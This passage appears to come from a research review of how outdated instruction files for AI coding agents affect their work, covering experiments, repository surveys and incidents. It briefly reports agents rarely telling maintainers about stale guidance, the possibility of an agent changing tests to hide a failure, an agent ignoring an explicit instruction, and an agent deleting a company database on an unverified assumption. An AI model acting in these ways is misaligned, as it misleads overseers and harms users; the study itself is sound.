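The conflicts in these experiments were artificial, and they concerned how to write code. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, looked for real lines that had gone out of date because a file or folder had moved. They studied three in depth:

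- In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, AGENTS.md gives a command for running one group of tests. The tests moved to another folder in July 2026.
- In aghub, CLAUDE.md lists the steps for adding a component and places the new code in a folder that has since moved.
- In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the guidance names a file whose contents have moved to another file.

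Each line was correct when the developers wrote it, and each remained in its file through later edits, including 13 in cog. A recent edit to an instruction file is therefore weak evidence that every line in it is current.

The researchers created 22 tasks by adding small bugs to these projects and asking agents to fix them. They ran each task with the stale line, with a corrected line and with the line removed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both in Claude Code, completed 732 runs in total. The table shows how many runs used the outdated path (the old location of the file or folder).

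| Guidance | Stale line | Line removed | Line corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used an outdated path when the task led them to it. Nearly every fix ends with running the tests, so almost every agent needed the test command. Agents consulted the old procedure mostly when the bug report was vague. When the report named the faulty function and its current module, Haiku still went to the old folder in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20. No task required the file that had moved in cog, so the zeros in the last row don't mean that outdated locations are harmless in general.

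Agents fixed the bugs in 242 of 244 runs with the outdated line, 240 of 244 with the corrected line and 242 of 244 with neither. A benchmark that counted only successful fixes would therefore have shown almost no difference.

The command in pyflow's file pointed to a test folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had passed its output through `tail` or `head`, which shorten long output, and the system reported that program's success instead of the test command's failure. In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one attempt ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these attempts as errors. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix was one of these attempts. All 40 of Sonnet's runs later ran real tests, but in those 19, an agent that stopped after the first check would have reported an untested fix.

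Sonnet did modestly more work with the stale test command, making 7.8 tool calls in a typical run, compared with 5.8 with the corrected command. Mehtiyev and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because the difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for multiple comparisons. They did not detect a reliable difference for Haiku, whose runs varied widely, or in the other two projects as a whole.

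Two extra calls add little to one session, but every later session can repeat them. If 300 sessions each needed two extra calls, the project would use 600 calls that editing one line could have prevented. The agents used an outdated path in 133 runs and found the current one in 130 of these, usually by searching the project. They mentioned the outdated path in only 21 final replies and never suggested correcting the instruction file. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Leaving the file alone was defensible because the users had asked only for a bug fix, but when agents didn't mention the problem, the maintainers had no reason to look for it.

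Whether Sonnet mentioned the missing test folder depended on when it discovered that the folder was missing. With a specific bug report, it usually discovered this while checking its fix, and it mentioned the missing folder in 17 of 20 runs. With a vague report, it discovered this earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned it in none of 20 runs.

### Why a wrong path does less harm than a wrong convention

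Xu and Wu found that stale files led to code that conflicted with the project, while Mehtiyev and colleagues found almost no effect on the finished work. Both studies used Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference. In both, the model usually followed the outdated line when the task called for it, but what happened afterward differed.

A command that points to a missing folder fails, so the agent can tell that something is wrong without deciding whether the file or the code is more trustworthy, and it can search for the folder. But a call to `print` works as well as a call to `logging`, so nothing prompts the agent to reconsider. Claude Code's changes passed the tests in all 80 of Xu and Wu's runs that omitted the sentence, even though 86.4% of its choices followed the stale file. Those tests checked what the program did, while most of the disputed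 conventions concerned how the code was written.

The same difference applies to outdated knowledge of libraries. A call to a function that no longer exists produces an error, which helped models correct themselves in tests by Misra and colleagues. A library version with a security flaw, however, installs normally, and the flaw may go unnoticed for years.

An error message helps only if the agent sees it. Shortening the output hid the failed test command, and in 16 runs Haiku had turned off error messages itself. An agent can also remove the warning by changing the tests along with the code, which is one reason to check its work against the original tests, as Xu and Wu did. Mehtiyev and colleagues recommend that agent software check whether the paths in an instruction file exist, and that agents treat "no tests ran" as a failure. They have not tested these safeguards, but both are simple.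 Conventions are harder to check automatically, because a program can detect that the file and the code differ but can't determine which one the team prefers.

Correcting either kind of outdated line works better than deleting it. In Mohammadi and colleagues' comparison, deleting the bad rules raised the share of better choices from 0% to 33%, while correct rules raised it to 100%. Deleting the test command in pyflow did not reduce Sonnet's work. It still made 7.8 tool calls in a typical run because it had to find out how to start the tests. In aghub, agents without the old line still guessed the old folder in a quarter of the runs.

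Deletion is riskier when the agent can't find the missing information anywhere else. Mohammadi and colleagues removed the files that contained values an agent needed for its task. Claude Opus reported in all eight trials that it couldn't proceed, while GPT-5 in Codex CLI made a confident but wrong change every time.

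## Reports from repositories and production systems

In the experiments on coding agents, the researchers knew that a project's guidance was outdated because they had written it that way or had searched for such cases. Developers usually don't know when the guidance in their own files is outdated. Surveys of code repositories give some idea of how common the problem is, but evidence that it causes failures in ordinary work comes mainly from the accounts of developers and companies.

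### References to code that no longer exists

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an existing documentation checker on the instruction files of 356 public repositories. The checker picks out words that look like the names of functions, files or other parts of a program. It flags a name as stale if the code contained it when developers first saved the instruction file but no longer does. It flagged at least one name in 82 repositories, or 23.0%.

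A much smaller share of individual references was outdated. The checker found 18,048 names in the original code, and 230 of them (1.27%) had since disappeared. At least half of the affected repositories had only one flagged reference. In the project dagu, for example, a CLAUDE.md file still mentioned the function `runDAGs`, which developers had apparently renamed.

One of the researchers checked 50 of the flags by hand and judged 32 to be genuine, 12 to be false alarms and six to be unclear. The false alarms came from ordinary words that had appeared in the code at some point. If that 64% rate of genuine flags holds in every repository, between 15% and 19% of the repositories have a genuinely stale reference.

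A name can also disappear from the code without making the instruction wrong. "Do not use the old payments library" is still good advice after the team has deleted that library. But the checker misses names that developers added to the file in later edits, and it can't detect changes to conventions that involve no name. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0% as a "feasibility signal" rather than a precise estimate.

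Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects. They could not find about 5% of these paths. After reviewing samples by hand, they estimated that 2.2% of all the paths were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' README files, which developers write for people. On this measure, instruction files are about as accurate as ordinary documentation.

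A low error rate per line can still affect many projects. The average project in this survey had about 12 such mentions. If the errors were spread evenly, the share of projects with at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.022)^12.3 ≈ 24%

The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster. One repository in Treude and Baltes's sample had 20 flags.

Developers fixed 61% of the paths that became outdated when code moved, usually in the same commit (a saved set of changes) as the move. They were much less likely to resolve conflicts between the code and rules about which parts of a program may use which others. Ghimire and Damian confirmed that existing code already broke 33 of 184 such rules (18%) on the day developers wrote them, and nearly all of these conflicts remained. These 33 rules often described the structure a team wanted, and they weren't stale because they had never matched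 the code.

This is evidence from real projects that an instruction file can be more up to date than the code. An agent given Xu and Wu's instruction to follow existing code would probably copy the violations in these cases. The survey doesn't show how often the file is the outdated source when the two disagree, which determines whether their instruction helps on balance.

### Files that nobody has edited

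Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, found that developers had never modified 73.8% of AI configuration files after first saving them. The files came from the 217 company repositories, out of 441 studied, that had AI configuration meeting the researchers' criteria. The files included tool settings and reusable commands as well as instruction files. The researchers followed them for about 14 months, until February 2026, so many may have been too new to need changes.

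*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 58.45% of 6,145 agent configuration files had only one commit, but 66.5% were less than six months old, so many had had little time to be edited. Among files created since the start of 2024, the median was 0.4 commits a month for agent configuration and 0.75 for files that automate a project's tests and releases. Developers edited the agent files less often, but the gap is smaller than the share with a single commit might suggest.

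Other surveys give lower figures. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025), half of 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular and active repositories and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them. Developers had later edited 81.8% of these sets of instructions.

| Study | What it counted | Never edited |
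|---|---|---|
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | AI configuration files in company repositories | 73.8% |
| *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* | Agent configuration files | 58.5% |
| *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* | AGENTS.md files in open-source projects | 50% |
| Zarzycki | AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md together, in popular repositories | 18.2% |

The 73.8% is a poor guide to instruction files in general. Popular projects have more contributors to notice a mistake. Zarzycki also treated both files in a repository as one set, counting an edit to either as an edit to the set, and collected the data in October 2026, when many files had existed for longer.

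Xu and Wu list files that a tool generated and nobody reviewed among the problems most often found in practice, citing *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026). That paper describes this problem, but the three most common problems in its sample of 100 popular projects were rules that automatic style checks already enforce, excessive length, and specialised instructions that agents load in every session. In Zarzycki's census, developers had edited instructions with signs of automatic generation about as often as other instructions (82.4% and 81.7%).

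Counting a file's edits shows how much attention it gets, but checking whether it is correct requires comparing it with the code. An unedited file may be entirely correct, since the command for running a project's tests can stay the same for years. Edits can also leave outdated lines in place, as in the cog project, where one survived 13 later edits.

### How long an outdated line lasts

Xu and Wu also traced outdated instructions in two large, actively maintained projects in 2026. Supabase, which makes a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages. Xu and Wu report that for 13 days afterward, a file of instructions for agents still listed React 18 and included an instruction to skip React 19 patterns. In OpenAI's Codex CLI project, an AGENTS.md file contained an instruction for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed. The maintainers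 later corrected both files.

A survey that checks each project once will miss many errors this short-lived. A check on a random day of the year would have had about a 4% chance of catching the Supabase line while it was wrong and a 7% chance of catching the Codex line. More projects may therefore have outdated guidance at some point in a year than a single check finds. These two cases can't show how long such lines usually last, because Xu and Wu chose cases that maintainers had already corrected, and lines that nobody has noticed may have been outdated for much longer.

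Xu and Wu don't report whether any agent acted on these lines. An agent looking for the deleted document would find it missing, as agents did with the missing test folder in an earlier experiment. Code in the React 18 style might still run, so the Supabase line could have affected an agent's work without causing an error.

### Developers' own accounts

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes building a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation with Claude Code, which wrote all the code. Agents could look up 34 documents about the project's subsystems. On at least two occasions, an outdated document led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, a document about combat still referred to stored character statistics after the project had switched to computed ones, and the agent connected the damage calculations to the old system. The code looked correct, and the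 mistake was not found until testing, during the same session.

The claim that the outdated document led to the error is well supported, because Vasilopoulos could compare the document, the earlier code change and the agent's new code. However, he doesn't report repeating the task with a corrected document. The two failures in 283 sessions (0.7%) aren't a failure rate, because he counted only the failures he noticed and many of the sessions may not have involved an outdated document. He also spent one to two hours a week keeping the documents current, so a less careful team might have more failures. To reduce this work, he wrote a program that warns the agent at the start of a session when code has changed but its document hasn't.

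Outdated training data can have a similar effect, even when no document is wrong. In Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026), Waldek Mastykarz describes a test for the team behind the SharePoint Framework, a toolkit for extending the company's SharePoint software. The team was preparing a new command-line tool to replace a long-established project generator. When Microsoft asked an agent to set up a project, the agent used the old generator. Even when told explicitly to use the new tool, it treated the request as imprecisely worded and used the old one again.

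Mastykarz attributes this to the ten years of tutorials and forum answers about the old tool. He adds that a name such as "the SPFx CLI" sounds like a description, so a model may treat it as another name for the old tool. The test can't separate these explanations. It was also run before the new tool was widely released, so the model may have had no training text about it. In that case, even a few tutorials on the old tool could have been enough to produce this result.

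Microsoft doesn't name the model or give the number of runs, so the account shows only that an agent can make this choice. Mastykarz recommends supplying the exact new command and an explicit warning not to use the old one. He claims the warning works more reliably than naming the replacement alone, but gives no figures. The general advice fits the experiments by Ashik and colleagues, in which models given documentation for a named replacement seldom kept the old call.

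### The Amazon outage

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Citing the *Financial Times*, Roytburg reports four serious incidents in one week, including six hours when customers couldn't check out or see prices. Amazon publicly confirmed that in one recent incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice "that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". This admission is more credible because Amazon has an interest in playing down problems with its AI tools.

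In the same statement, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to affect too much. The two descriptions are compatible because they cover different steps. A wiki page went out of date, an AI tool gave bad advice based on it, an engineer followed that advice, and the company's systems failed to limit the damage. Amazon names the last two steps as the cause, but an up-to-date wiki page might also have prevented the incident.

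The statement leaves out most of the details needed to compare this incident with the experiments. Amazon doesn't identify the outage or the model. It also doesn't say whether the tool had found a newer page, so it's unclear whether the tool chose between conflicting documents or had only the old one. The word "inferred" could also mean that the tool drew a conclusion the page didn't support. The headline of Roytburg's article links the site's crashes in general to the old wiki, but Amazon's statement links only one incident to it.

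Roytburg also reports a dispute about the wider role of AI. According to the *Financial Times*, an early version of an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and someone removed the phrase before staff met to discuss them. Amazon denies that AI-written code contributed to any of the outages under discussion. Even if the early version was accurate, the phrase covers any change made with AI assistance, so it isn't evidence of further errors from outdated documents.

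### Finding the cause of an incident

An AI agent can also be confidently wrong without having read anything outdated. Reports of the deletion of a database at the company PocketOS in April 2026 describe an agent that had broad permissions and acted on an assumption it hadn't verified. They don't describe an outdated document. Updating the company's documentation would not have addressed either problem, but narrower permissions or a required confirmation might have prevented the deletion.

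Incident reports can show that a type of failure happens outside the laboratory and, if detailed enough, how it happened. They can't show how often it happens, because that requires counting every time an agent read outdated guidance, including the times nothing went wrong. Companies rarely publish such counts, and the incidents that become public tend to be serious. None of the accounts above involves an agent copying an outdated value into a customer's record, a failure that the tests of memory stores didn't cover either.

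Agents' own reports would also be a poor basis for a count. In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, the agents' final replies revealed only about one in six of the runs that used an outdated path.

An agent's explanation of its mistake is also weak evidence of the cause. When a user asks "Why did you do that?", the model produces a plausible account from the text in its context, which may include the user's suspicions. In Naphade's test, described earlier, when a model was asked which document had most influenced its answer, it usually named the wrong one. Reasoning that a model writes before it acts, like the reasoning Microsoft examined, can't be a response to the failure, but it may still leave out what decided the choice.

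A log of what the agent read and did is better evidence, because it can show that an outdated page was in the context before the mistake and whether a newer page was there too. To test whether the old page caused the mistake, a company could restore the same starting conditions in an isolated copy of its systems and run the task several times each with the old page and a corrected one. The old page was probably a cause if the mistake occurred mostly with that version, but investigators would have to look for another cause if it occurred equally often with both.
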